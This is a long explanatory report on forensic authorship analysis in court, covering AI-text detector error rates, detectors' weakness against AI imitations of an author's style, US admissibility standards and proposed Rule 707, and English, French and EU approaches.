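General-purpose language models have since become about as accurate as these products. Desai and colleagues gave ten of them 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, one at a time, and asked how much of the wording and the ideas came from AI. Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly labelled the wording of one of 9,687 human-written English texts as AI-written. A newer version of Pangram made no such errors, and both detected about 97% of the texts written entirely by AI. Their false positive rates on similar texts are therefore probably no higher than about 0.05% for Gemini and 0.03% for Pangram. One co-author works for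 Pangram's maker, but other tests have also found very few false positives for Pangram.

The rate of false flags depends heavily on the model. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrongly flagged about 208 (2.15%) of the same human texts. Gemini 4 Carbon also flagged 0.5% of 812 newer news articles that Pangram classified as human, though nobody has confirmed that people wrote them all.

Detectors miss much more AI text when it imitates a particular author. In July 2026 the research group Epoch AI tested three detectors on passages of about 500 words. The human passages came from 99 well-known writers and predated ChatGPT. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote imitations after seeing five passages by the writer being imitated, and then wrote on the same topics without being asked to imitate anyone.

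| Detector | Human passages flagged as AI (of 495) | Plain AI passages missed (of 297) | Imitations missed (of 297) | Scientific imitations missed (of 99) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 | 0 | 30 | 25 |
| GPTZero | 0 | 2 | 32 | 24 |
| Originality.ai | 19 | 1 | 53 | 29 |

Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a detection would lower the miss rate for imitations from 10% to 6% for Pangram and from 11% to 9% for GPTZero.

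A verdict of "human" is therefore much weaker evidence when somebody may have used AI to imitate the suspect. Pangram labelled every human passage "human" and none of the plain AI ones, so that verdict has a likelihood ratio of at least about 100 in favour of a human writer if the alternative is plain AI text. The ratio is about 10 if the alternative is an AI imitation. It is about 4 for imitations of scientific writing, and about 2 for those that Gemini wrote, because Pangram missed nearly half of them.

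### Why a low average may not protect everyone

Mikros lists high false positive rates for non-native writers of English among the main weaknesses of AI detectors. This is likely because some detectors, such as GPTZero, treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language may rely more on common words and set phrases. In Jemama and Kumar's tests, a cut-off based on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the wording is, that flagged about 90% of the AI essays would also have flagged about 15% of the human ones. Writers with a limited vocabulary could easily be overrepresented among those wrongly flagged.

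The newest results are more encouraging, but they cover few learners of English. Desai and colleagues' collection included 657 essays by such writers. If all of these were among the 9,687 human texts, Pangram mistook none of them for AI writing, but its actual error rate for learners could still be nearly 0.5%, about 15 times the upper limit for the whole set. The researchers also left all non-English texts out of the false positive test because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them. The test therefore provides little evidence about how Pangram would classify the work of a suspect who writes in Polish and translates it by machine.

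Definitions of AI-written text differ in how they treat light editing. Desai and colleagues counted the wording of a human-written text as AI-written if an AI had made any changes to it. In one of their collections, the lightest edits changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the editing passes a certain threshold. A letter whose spelling and grammar an AI has corrected could therefore count as AI-written under one definition and human under the other. An expert who reports that a detector labelled a text "AI" should say which definition the detector uses, or a court may conclude that an AI wrote a letter when it only corrected a few commas.

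A court can also infer little about one detector from another's low error rate. The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing* describes a test by an American writers' organisation in which some products recognised every human text as human and others recognised none. Originality.ai did well in that test, but 16 of its 19 false positives in Epoch AI's test were passages of published fiction. According to The Decoder, GPTZero and Originality.ai also struggled with very short texts in Jabarian and Imas's study, and most criminal texts are short.

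The other side's expert also cannot always examine how a detector reached its verdict. The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style* reports that Pangram's founder has called the company's detector a black box, because nobody can trace how it reaches its verdicts.

### When AI wrote everything

An ordinary authorship comparison weighs the hypothesis that the suspect chose the words against the hypothesis that another person did. If an AI wrote the whole text, both are false. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 public journal reviews, and the AI-text detector Pangram flagged 770 of them as AI-generated. The language models in their study named the reviewers of only 1% to 4% of the flagged reviews.

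The style may still show which company's AI wrote the text. Claude Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 99.8% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, though it rarely identified the exact model. But knowing the company is weak evidence against any one person. If the suspect always uses one company's chatbot and a fifth of the other possible writers do too, finding that this company's AI wrote the letter has a likelihood ratio of at most about 5.

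The suspect's chatbot history would be much better evidence, because it could show whether someone using the suspect's account asked for the letter and what they asked for. Someone who asked for a firm complaint and received a threat may still have chosen to send it, but that is a different accusation from writing the threat.

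## What do courts require, and what have they done with this evidence?

American judges have usually let authorship experts testify, but some have let them only point out similarities between texts, not say who wrote them. Most of these experts worked by close reading. *Forensic Linguistics: Art or Science?* (2024), by the law professor Loren Selznick, surveys the reported American decisions. Eleven of them concern written texts, and none appears to have involved a neural network or a language model. Lawyers who want to use such a system therefore have to argue from the general rules on expert evidence and from rulings about human experts.

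### The American tests

Under *Frye v. United States* (1923), a court admitted scientific evidence only if the relevant scientists generally accepted the method behind it. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court made that acceptance one of several factors for federal judges to consider, along with whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, what its known or potential error rate is, and whether standards control its use. Most states now use *Daubert* or something similar, though Illinois, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington still follow *Frye*.

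*Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to screen out unreliable scientific testimony to cover all expert testimony. It also made the *Daubert* list flexible, because some of its questions make little sense outside science. The Court gave the example of a perfume tester who can distinguish 140 odours at a sniff. A judge might ask whether other perfume testers would accept that person's training, but it would make little sense to ask for a peer-reviewed theory behind the skill.

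Federal Rule of Evidence 702 puts these rulings into four requirements. The expert's knowledge must help the judge or jury, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has expressly required the party offering the expert to show that each requirement is more likely than not met. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the rule was changed because many courts had been treating these requirements as questions of how much weight the jury should give the testimony.

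The amendment makes some older authorship rulings less useful as precedents. According to Selznick, two federal courts, in 2019 and 2020, treated cross-examination as the main remedy if a linguist had drawn an unjustified conclusion from accepted premises. That is close to the practice the amendment was meant to stop. A judge today should let the jury hear the conclusion only after finding that it follows reliably from the method.

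### The *Daubert* factors applied to three kinds of system

| Factor | Counted features | Neural embedding | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Many tests, which an opposing expert can repeat with the same texts. | Many tests, repeatable if the model is public. | Some tests, but each applies to one version and one prompt. |
| Peer review and publication | A large literature going back decades. | An established literature, mostly in computer science. | A young literature. The largest test of naming from memory dates from late 2026. |
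| Error rate | Known for many kinds of English text, and high for most short ones. | Known for some of the same texts. Retraining the model requires a new measurement. | Known for some researchers and forum users, but not for people who write only private messages. |
| Standards | Software can fix the steps, but the expert still chooses the comparison texts. | The expert also chooses the threshold. | No agreed rules on prompts, reasoning settings or refusals. |
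| Acceptance | Partial, because linguists disagree about counting and close reading. | Harder to show among linguists. | Too early to show. |

Selznick argues that computational authorship analysis satisfies all five factors, but the argument is weak on two of them, including the error rate. Selznick cites a comparison of 39 computational tests in which a weighted combination was up to 97% accurate at choosing between two possible authors, given long enough samples by both. That is little evidence of how accurate it would be on a short threat that anyone might have sent.

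The other weak answer is about standards. Selznick points to an association of computational linguists whose members can become fellows by, among other things, publishing research and speaking at conferences. Fellowship may show that a linguist is serious about the subject, but it doesn't specify how many words an analysis needs or which texts to compare, so two fellows could analyse the same letter in quite different ways.

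*Daubert* also sets no maximum error rate. An expert who reports how often LambdaG is wrong on short texts addresses the question of error better than one who offers only long experience. The judge must still decide whether a match on such a text is strong enough to help the jury. Federal judges can also exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs the evidence's value.

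The last requirement of Rule 702, that the expert reliably apply the method to the facts of the case, is probably the hardest for all three kinds of system to meet. A neural network may be reliable on long Amazon reviews, but that doesn't show it is reliable on a three-line threat. The natural way for an expert to show this is to validate the system under case conditions, meaning on texts of the same length and kind as those in the case. For a language model that identifies people from its training data, these conditions include how well that data covers the suspect.

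### What American courts have decided

Selznick found that judges did not consistently use the *Daubert* factors for authorship experts, whichever method the expert used. These are nine of the eleven decisions:

| Case | Expert and method | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Clifford* (1982, appeal 1983) | Early computational analysis | The trial judge excluded it as "insufficiently advanced". The appeals court let the jury consider similarities between the texts. |
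| *United States v. Van Wyk* (2000) | FBI agent, close reading | Limited to comparing the texts, with no opinion on who wrote them. |
| *New Jersey v. McGuire* (2011) | Close reading for the prosecution, computational analysis for the defence | Both experts could compare the texts. |
| *Fahlman v. Lagomarsino* (2012) | Close reading, in a dispute over a will | The expert could say that the dead person had not written a letter. |
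| *Ceglia v. Zuckerberg* (2013) | Close reading, in a written declaration | A magistrate relied on it in recommending how to decide the case without a trial. |
| *People v. Coleman* (2014) | A linguist on each side, close reading | One could point out similarities and the other differences. |
| *In re Masters* (2019) | Close reading, in a challenge to a conviction | The expert could say that the prisoner had more likely than not not written incriminating documents. |
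| *Dutcher v. Bold Films* (2019) | Close reading | Admitted without restrictions. |
| *Kleiman v. Wright* (2020) | Close reading | The expert could say that the questioned and known texts probably shared an author. |

In the other two cases, the courts rejected the linguist's evidence for reasons unrelated to the method. In one, a party had submitted it too late, and in the other, it was irrelevant to the issue. Selznick also notes that the computational linguist Carole Chaski has described three further hearings after which courts allowed Chaski to testify. Reported rulings probably leave out many cases, since linguists often testify without objection.

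*Van Wyk* shows the problem with allowing an expert to describe only similarities. The judge excluded the agent's conclusion because the method had no scientific basis and couldn't establish identity, but still let him tell the jury how common or rare a writing habit was in his experience. That is an estimate of how many other people share the habit, the part of the analysis that most needed data. The jury could then draw the excluded conclusion itself, without hearing an error rate.

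Chaski (2013), in *Best Practices and Admissibility of Forensic Author Identification*, describes a habit that the agent in *Van Wyk* presented as unique to the writer. The typed texts had "don;t", while the handwritten ones had "don't". Chaski attributes the semicolon to the typist failing to press the shift key, a common mistake among beginners on a typewriter. If so, many other inexperienced typists would have made the same mistake, and it would not have appeared in anything the suspect wrote by hand.

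The same compromise would not work for a neural embedding, because an expert barred from giving a conclusion could report only the distance between two lists of numbers. With n-gram tracing or LambdaG, the expert could show the jury the shared phrases, but would also need to show the differences. In *Coleman*, the other side's linguist showed the differences. The jury then had lists of both similarities and differences, which is fairer than having only one but still doesn't show how to weigh them.

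Courts seem more comfortable with an opinion that somebody did not write a text than with an opinion that they did. This preference makes some sense in criminal cases, since the prisoner in *Masters* risked a great deal if the evidence was wrongly excluded. It makes less sense as a judgement about reliability, because methods also miss true matches, and in a dispute over a will either mistake may cost an innocent person money. The wording in *Masters*, "more likely than not", also went further than a likelihood ratio, because whether something is more likely than not depends on the other evidence in the case as well.

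### The dispute among scholars

Selznick thinks courts should admit authorship experts who use computational analysis and those who rely on close reading, but ask them different questions. Computational analysis is science, so the *Daubert* factors apply. Close reading is "other specialized knowledge", like a fraud examiner's experience of suspicious accounts. For that, courts should ask about the linguist's training, whether people outside the field rely on such work, and whether the linguist has considered other explanations.

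When the texts are too few for a program to reach an acceptable accuracy, a linguist may still notice something useful, such as the many German features in the ransom notes of the 1932 Lindbergh kidnapping. But Selznick shows how uncertain such observations are. One linguist might think a German speaker wrote the first note, because the writer capitalises "Mony" and uses "gut" for "good". Another might suspect a native English speaker in disguise, because the writer spells "signature" and "indication" correctly but gets "where" and "ready" wrong.

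Selznick's own test for close reading is also too easy to pass. One question is whether studies show that the expert does better than lay people. Selznick knows of no such studies for authorship and relies instead on judges who said that these experts could help a jury. Another question is whether the field is known to reach reliable results. Selznick again relies on courts, which have admitted such evidence. If each court relies on earlier courts in this way, nobody has to measure how often the experts are wrong.

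Chaski would require that measurement before an expert testifies. The researcher tests a method outside any lawsuit, using texts of known authorship that are as short, messy and varied as those in real cases. These tests also show how much writing the method needs. Chaski argues that experience with many cases is no substitute for this testing, because it shows only that people keep hiring the expert. As an expert who uses the computational approach, Chaski has a professional interest in the argument, but the point is hard to dispute after Donald Foster's supposed record of 152 correct attributions.

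Chaski suggests that researchers set a minimum accuracy, such as 80%, 90% or 95%, before using a method in casework. LambdaG would fall short of even 80% on texts like the TripAdvisor reviews but would meet the 95% minimum on texts like the chat logs. A court that adopted such a rule would judge a method by its accuracy in the type of case at hand, which is better than asking whether "forensic linguistics" is reliable. However, a cut-off would also exclude weak evidence that an accurate likelihood ratio could present as weak.

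Ainsworth and Juola (2019) make the strongest claim for the field in *Who Wrote This?*. They argue that testing validity and measuring error rates are the *Daubert* factors that best guarantee reliability, and that authorship attribution can be a model of such testing for other forensic fields that compare patterns. This is fair as a claim about research practice, because researchers have run shared competitions with known answers and published even poor results. But the expert in a given case may not have used a method that did well in those tests, and the tests may not have resembled the case.

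Selznick argues that evidence can be useful without being unique, so authorship analysis can help even though nobody has proved idiolects unique. Courts accept blood types as evidence, and about 40 million people have the rarest one, AB-negative. If only three people could have committed a crime, and just one of them has the AB-negative blood found at the scene, the match is strong evidence against that person. The reasoning is right, but the comparison makes authorship analysis seem stronger than it is, for two reasons. AB-negative blood is known to occur in about 0.5% of the world's population, whereas few analysts know how rare a writing habit is among the possible writers. A blood test also rules out the other two suspects almost completely, while a difference in style only makes them less likely to be the writer.

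### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 covers an expert who relies on a machine, but it doesn't clearly cover a witness who only repeats the machine's output. In an article abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), Jeffrey Bellin of Vanderbilt Law School points out that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. An officer could presumably also testify that a chatbot had named the defendant as the writer of a threat.

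The federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the original wording, given in *Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026), a court could admit machine-generated evidence without an expert only if the evidence met the requirements of Rule 702. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal, with the Justice Department dissenting, and the public could comment until February 2026.

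The proposal has since stalled. Furman, who chairs the committee, reports that it decided on 7 May 2026 not to move the rule forward and redrafted it for further study. Commenters had complained, among other things, that the term "machine-generated" was too broad. A few thought the rule addressed a problem that did not yet exist, while others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that no version could take effect for over three years.

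The committee met again in October. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the meeting opened with a panel on deepfakes, or faked recordings and images, which are a separate problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project. Federal judges do not have to apply Rule 707 now and may never have to.

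The redraft is still the most detailed official statement of what an American court might ask about an authorship program. The party offering the output would have to give notice and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could be enough. The accompanying note tells judges to consider:

- whether the training data represents the population in the case
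- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether others can reproduce or audit the output
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system
- whether the opposing party knows enough about how and why it works

A prompted language model would have trouble with nearly all of these. The note also says that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually find that the method hasn't been shown to be reliable. An expert could overcome this by explaining how the system was trained and showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. Only the company behind a leading closed model knows in detail how it was trained, so a police expert could present evidence of a low error rate but could hardly explain the training.

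N-gram tracing has the opposite problem. Any competent analyst can explain it, but may not be able to show a low error rate for a text as short as a threat. It seems right for that to count against the method, because explaining how a program counts nine-character sequences doesn't make its answer correct.

There is a reasonable case against applying the test for human experts to machine evidence at all. Testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) published for its January hearing urged the committee to write standards specifically for machines, so that readers would not have to adapt terms meant for human experts. Other commenters suggested the same. The objection is that AI evidence would then face different rules depending on whether an expert presented it.

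Bellin would instead extend the ban on hearsay to statements by AI. Hearsay is, roughly, a witness's report of what somebody else said outside court, offered as proof that it was true. Courts generally exclude it but allow many exceptions. Furman reports the committee's view that hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its remedy is to bring the speaker to court for cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That explains why the present rule doesn't apply, but it is a weak reason not to extend it. If nobody can cross-examine an AI system, courts have more reason to exclude its output unless someone can show that the output is reliable.

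### Detector scores in a Texas prosecution

Justice Department lawyers have already put results from a related tool, the AI-text detector Pangram, before a federal judge. In a voter-fraud prosecution in the Northern District of Texas, they ran several defence filings through Pangram and attached the results to one of their own arguments, according to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Uses Pangram AI Detector Against Defense Attorneys* (2026), which summarises a report by the news site 404 Media. They called the defence's work "defense by ChatGPT" and wrote that humans on the defence team had drafted almost nothing of substance.

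404 Media described the Pangram results as mixed, and they did not show that AI had drafted the entire text of the briefs. The government answered that most of the unflagged text consisted of quotations, evidence and other people's statements. That may be true, but it is the lawyers' own interpretation, and the detector did not measure it.

The scores also added little, because some of the filings already disclosed that AI had helped with portions of them, as a recent local rule required. The dispute was about how much the lawyers had contributed, and a detector can't show who thought of an argument or who checked it. One defence lawyer, Mario Herrera, similarly said that Pangram can't determine who wrote a document or whether the law in it is correct. He said that he had reviewed and edited the text, and that the government had identified no false citations.

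Judge Mark Pittman wrote that the court was "disturbed" by meritless arguments "so clearly generated by artificial intelligence". The passage Bot Mutiny quotes doesn't mention Pangram, so it is poor evidence that the judge accepted the detector as reliable. The government did not use Pangram's scores to prove the defendant's guilt to a jury, and the redrafted Rule 707 would not have covered them because it concerns evidence presented at trial. A detector can therefore influence a judge's view of one side's lawyers without meeting the standards for expert evidence.

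### The defence's right to examine the system

A defendant needs access to an authorship program to test it properly, and American courts have disagreed about how much access defendants get to commercial forensic software. The leading cases concern TrueAllele, a program that interprets mixtures of DNA. In *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015), a California appeals court overturned an order to disclose the program's source code, accepting that it was a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered the code disclosed to the defence under conditions that would keep it confidential.

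The New Jersey approach is better for authorship systems because a confidentiality order protects the company's business while letting an expert look for mistakes. But the defence needs more than source code. For a counted-feature method, it also needs the comparison texts and the settings. For a neural embedding, it needs the trained network and the texts used to set the threshold. For a language model that names people from memory, it needs the same version of the model, the full prompt, every answer and the training data.

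Selznick similarly says that computational methods can't simply produce results from a locked "black box", and that the opposing expert must be able to examine the assumptions and judgements behind them. Applied strictly, this would exclude a closed language model however well it performed in tests. The redraft of Rule 707 is more lenient, because it would let strong validation make up for some of what nobody can explain. It also mentions research licences as a way for outsiders to get access, but these would help only if the company's terms allowed the expert to publish or testify about failures.

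The constitutional right to confront witnesses probably offers less help, because a defendant can question the expert who ran a program but not the program itself. The right may matter more when one person does the analysis and another testifies about it. Furman discusses *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), in which the Supreme Court held that an expert had violated this right by telling the jury what an absent analyst had stated. Lower courts disagree about whether an expert may even rely on such a statement, and most seem to say no.

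In the Starbuck case, Grieve and Grant divided the work, with one linguist analysing the texts and the other writing the report. An American prosecutor who did the same should be ready to call both as witnesses. Otherwise the defence could object that it had no chance to question the person who did the analysis.

### England and the CUSUM method

English courts have already had one bad experience with a statistical authorship test. CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", was a method that A. Q. Morton, a Scottish minister, promoted from the late 1980s. The analyst went through a text sentence by sentence and kept a running total of how far each sentence's length was above or below the average:

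Cₖ = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄), for sentences i = 1 to k

Here xᵢ is the number of words in sentence i and x̄ is the average for the text. The analyst made a second running total for a supposed habit, such as using two- or three-letter words, and laid one chart over the other. The analyst concluded that one person had written the whole text if the lines stayed together, and that somebody else had written part of it if they separated.

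Suppose three sentences have 10, 20 and 15 words, of which 4, 8 and 6 are short. The running totals of the differences from the average are −5, 0 and 0 for sentence length and −2, 0 and 0 for short words, so the two lines match exactly when drawn to suitable scales. If the second sentence had only 2 short words, the average number of short words would fall to 4, and the running totals for short words would become 0, −2 and 0. The lines would then separate, even though a single writer could easily produce such a sentence by listing some long names.

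Defence experts used CUSUM in the early 1990s to argue that police officers had written parts of disputed confessions, including in a 1991 case at the Court of Appeal in London. The method was popular only briefly. The psychologist David Canter tested it in 1992 and the statisticians Michael Hilton and David Holmes in 1993, and neither study found it reliable. On live British television, it failed to distinguish a convicted criminal's writing from the Lord Chief Justice's. The method wrongly assumed that a person's writing habits stay constant from sentence to sentence, and analysts judged by eye whether two lines on a graph had separated.

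Courts accepted the method before independent researchers had tested it properly, and its charts looked scientific. A percentage from a language model could mislead a court in the same way. But the episode is a weak argument against methods such as LambdaG, whose developers have published error rates from thousands of comparisons.

English judges have continued to admit authorship evidence based on close reading. At David Hodgson's murder trial in 2008, Malcolm Coulthard compared messages written by Jenny Nicholl and by Hodgson with texts sent from Nicholl's phone after she disappeared. The jury convicted Hodgson. Judges now ask whether expert evidence has a sufficiently reliable scientific basis. Under the Criminal Practice Directions, they should consider the quality of the data, whether the expert has allowed for uncertainty, whether others with relevant expertise have reviewed the material,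 and whether the expert followed established practice.

The Forensic Science Regulator's statutory code took effect in October 2023 and applies to the forensic activities it defines. A court may consider an expert's failure to follow the code, but a breach doesn't automatically exclude the evidence.

### France and the Villemin case

French criminal courts have no equivalent of *Daubert*. The Code of Criminal Procedure generally allows any kind of evidence, and judges and jurors decide according to their personal conviction. The safeguards apply before trial, when an investigating judge usually appoints the expert and the parties can comment on the findings and ask for a second opinion.

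The best-known French use of stylometry is in the case of Grégory Villemin, a four-year-old boy found dead in the river Vologne in October 1984. His family had received anonymous calls and letters for years, and in another letter someone claimed responsibility for his death. In 2020 the French press reported that the Swiss company OrphAnalytics had used stylometry to analyze the anonymous letters for the investigation. No trial has tested that analysis, so the case has produced no ruling on whether the technique is reliable.

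The case does show how much harm a wrong attribution can do. In 1985 handwriting experts pointed to the boy's mother, Christine Villemin, as the probable writer, and an investigating judge charged her with his murder. The courts cleared her completely in 1993. The letters are also short and may not all be by one person, two of the conditions under which stylometry is weakest.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI systems and leaves the admissibility of evidence to national law. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI that law enforcement authorities use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations or prosecutions, but doesn't mention authorship analysis by name.

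Whether the category covers an authorship program probably depends on what the police use it for. The category fits well if they are checking whether a suspect really worded a confession, because they are then judging the reliability of existing evidence. Using the program to find out who sent an anonymous threat produces new evidence instead. A lawyer could still argue that this falls under another high-risk use, the profiling of people during an investigation, or that writing style is a biometric feature. The Act's explanatory text gives voice, gait and keystroke patterns as examples of such features, but not writing style.

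A high-risk classification would impose duties that matter to the defence, including suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic records of use, human oversight and stated levels of accuracy. It could also apply to a general chatbot. If an organisation changes a system's intended purpose so that its use becomes high-risk, the Act treats that organisation as the system's provider. A police force that turned a chatbot into a tool for assessing confessions might therefore have to document a model whose training data it has never seen.

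The Act as passed in 2024 set these duties to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses of this kind.

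## What does combining methods add?

Combining methods usually makes an authorship finding more reliable, but by less than their agreement suggests. The gain depends on whether the methods make different mistakes. Experts often advise using machine learning only alongside other methods, and this advice can refer to any of three combinations:

| Combination | Errors it can catch | Errors it can miss |
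|---|---|---|
| Several algorithms | A quirk that misleads one program | Anything that misleads all of them, such as a shared topic or unsuitable comparison texts |
| An algorithm and a linguist | A false assumption about the texts, such as that one person wrote all of them | A mistake the linguist also makes, perhaps through knowing the expected answer |
| Authorship analysis and other evidence, such as device records | A missing candidate, or an imitation of the suspect | Uncertainty about who was using a shared device |

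### When two systems agree

Suppose two systems compare an anonymous letter with the writing of one of 200 equally likely employees, and each gives a likelihood ratio of 20. The systems are independent if, once we know whether this employee wrote the letter, one system's result doesn't help us predict the other's. In that case, the ratios multiply to 400, and the probability that this employee wrote the letter is 67%. If both systems respond to exactly the same features, the combined ratio stays at 20 and the probability is only 9%.

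Most pairs of systems probably fall between these extremes. An expert can find out where by counting how often both systems match the same pair of texts. Suppose each system matches 80% of same-writer pairs and 4% of different-writer pairs, with this overlap:

| Result | Same-writer pairs | Different-writer pairs | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems match | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Only system A matches | 10% | 2% | 5 |
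| Only system B matches | 10% | 2% | 5 |
| Neither matches | 10% | 94% | 0.11 |

Before anyone runs system B, a match by system A has a ratio of 20 (80 ÷ 4). If B agrees, the ratio rises to 35, and if B disagrees, it falls to 5. Agreement therefore strengthens the finding, but raises the probability that the employee wrote the letter only from 9% to 15%. If the systems were independent, both would wrongly match just 0.16% of different-writer pairs instead of 2%. An expert who tells a court that two methods agreed should also say how often they agree wrongly.

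According to Juola's slides, two tests that each have a 30% error rate are both wrong only 9% of the time. This calculation needs the same correction, because it assumes that the tests' errors are independent. If the second test repeats half of the first test's errors, both are wrong 15% of the time. But when there are several candidates, two mistaken tests may name different people, which would warn the analyst of an error.

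Testing a whole procedure avoids the problem, because the results already include any errors the methods share. In *The Rowling Protocol, Steven Bannon, and Rogue POTUS Staff*, Juola (2019) analysed a standard procedure based on the Rowling case, theoretically and empirically, and judged it accurate.

Agreement means much less if the analyst chose which methods to report after seeing their results. If ten methods each wrongly match 30% of innocent people, an innocent suspect will get three matches on average. An analyst who reports only the methods that matched can truthfully say that they agree.

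### Fusion by logistic regression

Fusion combines the scores of several systems into one likelihood ratio that allows for their overlap. The usual formula extends the one for calibrating a single system:

ln LR = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the systems' scores, a₁ to aₙ are their weights, and b shifts the total up or down. As in calibration, the software fits the weights and b to pairs that every system has scored, made up of texts of known authorship.

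If two systems each report a ratio of 20, each score is about 3.0, the natural logarithm of 20. If b is zero, weights of 1 give a fused ratio of 400, weights of 0.5 give 20, and weights of 0.6 give about 36. A system that adds no information beyond the others gets a weight near zero.

The weights used to combine the systems reflect how much the systems overlap on the training pairs, so they can't correct for overlap that occurs only in the case at hand, such as when a shared topic raises every system's score.

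Ishihara (2017), in *Strength of linguistic text evidence*, measured the gain from fusing three procedures, using chat messages that 115 people later sentenced as paedophiles had sent to undercover American police officers. One procedure used features such as vocabulary richness and punctuation, another used sequences of three words, and the third used sequences of three characters. The table compares the best single procedure with the fusion of all three (a lower Cllr is better).

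| Tokens in each sample | Cllr of best single procedure | Cllr after fusion |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 1,500 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 2,500 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

At 1,500 tokens, fusion cut the error rate from 15% to 5%, measured at the threshold where both kinds of error are equally common. It helped even at 500 tokens, where word sequences alone were almost useless (Cllr of 0.97). These are good results, but they come from the best-performing settings at each length and from only 39 test writers.

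Fusion hardly improved Cllr at 2,500 tokens. The word-sequence system had produced some strongly misleading likelihood ratios for different-writer pairs, and Ishihara thinks fusion may have carried these errors into the combined results.

Fusing each procedure's results at its best length lowered Cllr to 0.09, but the largest likelihood ratio was above 10²², which Ishihara considers unrealistic for so small a database. A method that limits ratios to what the data can support cut the maximum to about 28. If 200 employees were equally likely to have written a text, a ratio of 28 for one of them would mean only a 12% probability that this employee wrote it.

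More features don't always help. In tests on Amazon reviews by 2,157 people, a system calculated a likelihood ratio for each of the most common words and fused the ratios. As more words were added, its performance stopped improving at about 180 words and then got worse. Mikros cites a 2025 study of a related task, detecting AI-written text, in which extra hand-chosen features brought only marginal gains.

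### What a linguist can catch

A linguist can question an assumption that all the programs share. In 2014 an arbitration tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay $50 billion to former owners of the Yukos oil company. Russia challenged the award, partly by citing an analysis in which Carole Chaski concluded that the tribunal's assistant had written more than half of the award's sections.

Grant and Malcolm Coulthard replied that it was naive to assume each section of such a document had a single author. The Hague Court of Appeal accepted this criticism in 2020. Running more algorithms on the same sections would not have exposed the problem.

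But nobody has established how often linguists are wrong when they attribute texts by close reading. Grant says that practitioners tend not to publish standard procedures, which makes their work hard to test. In the Zuckerberg case, the linguist Gerald McMenamin compared 11 features and found differences in nine. Juola points out in his slides that it was unclear why McMenamin chose those 11 or whether nine differences were statistically significant. Ainsworth and Juola report that McMenamin's conclusions were controversial among forensic linguists.

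Without knowing linguists' error rate, an expert can't calculate how much a linguist's agreement adds to a program's result. Suppose linguists call 90% of same-writer pairs "consistent". If they also say this about 45% of different-writer pairs, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 2, but if they say it about only 9%, the ratio is 10. Fusion can include linguists' opinions only after linguists have judged enough pairs of known authorship to show which figure is closer to the truth.

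### Bias, and explaining the machine's answer

Knowing the story behind a case can change an expert's conclusion. In a small 2006 study, the psychologist Itiel Dror and colleagues gave fingerprint examiners prints they had already judged in real cases. Some of the prints now came with a story that pointed to the opposite answer. According to Grant, examiners who heard a story contradicted their earlier judgement in two-thirds of cases.

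This bias is harder to prevent in authorship analysis, because a linguist has to read the text, and a text such as a threat may itself describe the crime. Fingerprint examiners can compare prints without knowing what crime is being investigated.

A linguist who has seen the program's answer may also look for reasons to agree with it. If they would agree with any match the program reported, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1. LambdaG's shading makes reasons easy to find, because a linguist can usually think of why a highlighted phrase is distinctive. Linguists should therefore record their opinion before seeing the program's result.

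The forensic scientists Henry Swofford and Christophe Champod distinguish five levels of reliance on an algorithm, from optional assistance to a decision without human oversight. For authorship cases, Grant suggests one of two middle levels. In one, the expert forms an opinion first and must then check it against the algorithm, while in the other, the algorithm runs first and informs the expert's opinion. The first seems better because the algorithm's result can't influence the expert's initial opinion.

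Grant has a good reason for wanting a linguist involved. In a 2013 English case about a disputed will, the judge dismissed a heavily computational analysis, apparently in part because the linguist who presented it couldn't explain the result.

Grant expects that lawyers would probably not offer the evidence if the linguist and the algorithm disagree, and thinks this might be good for justice. Leaving the evidence out would prevent some false accusations. But a disagreement can also help the accused, so the prosecution should disclose it even if it doesn't use the evidence.

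### Adding device records and other evidence

Non-linguistic evidence, such as a login record, is likely to add the most because it doesn't depend on anyone's writing style. In the Barot case, the authorities brought charges on the linguistic evidence alone. Barot pleaded guilty before trial, and Grant says later evidence seems to support the plea.

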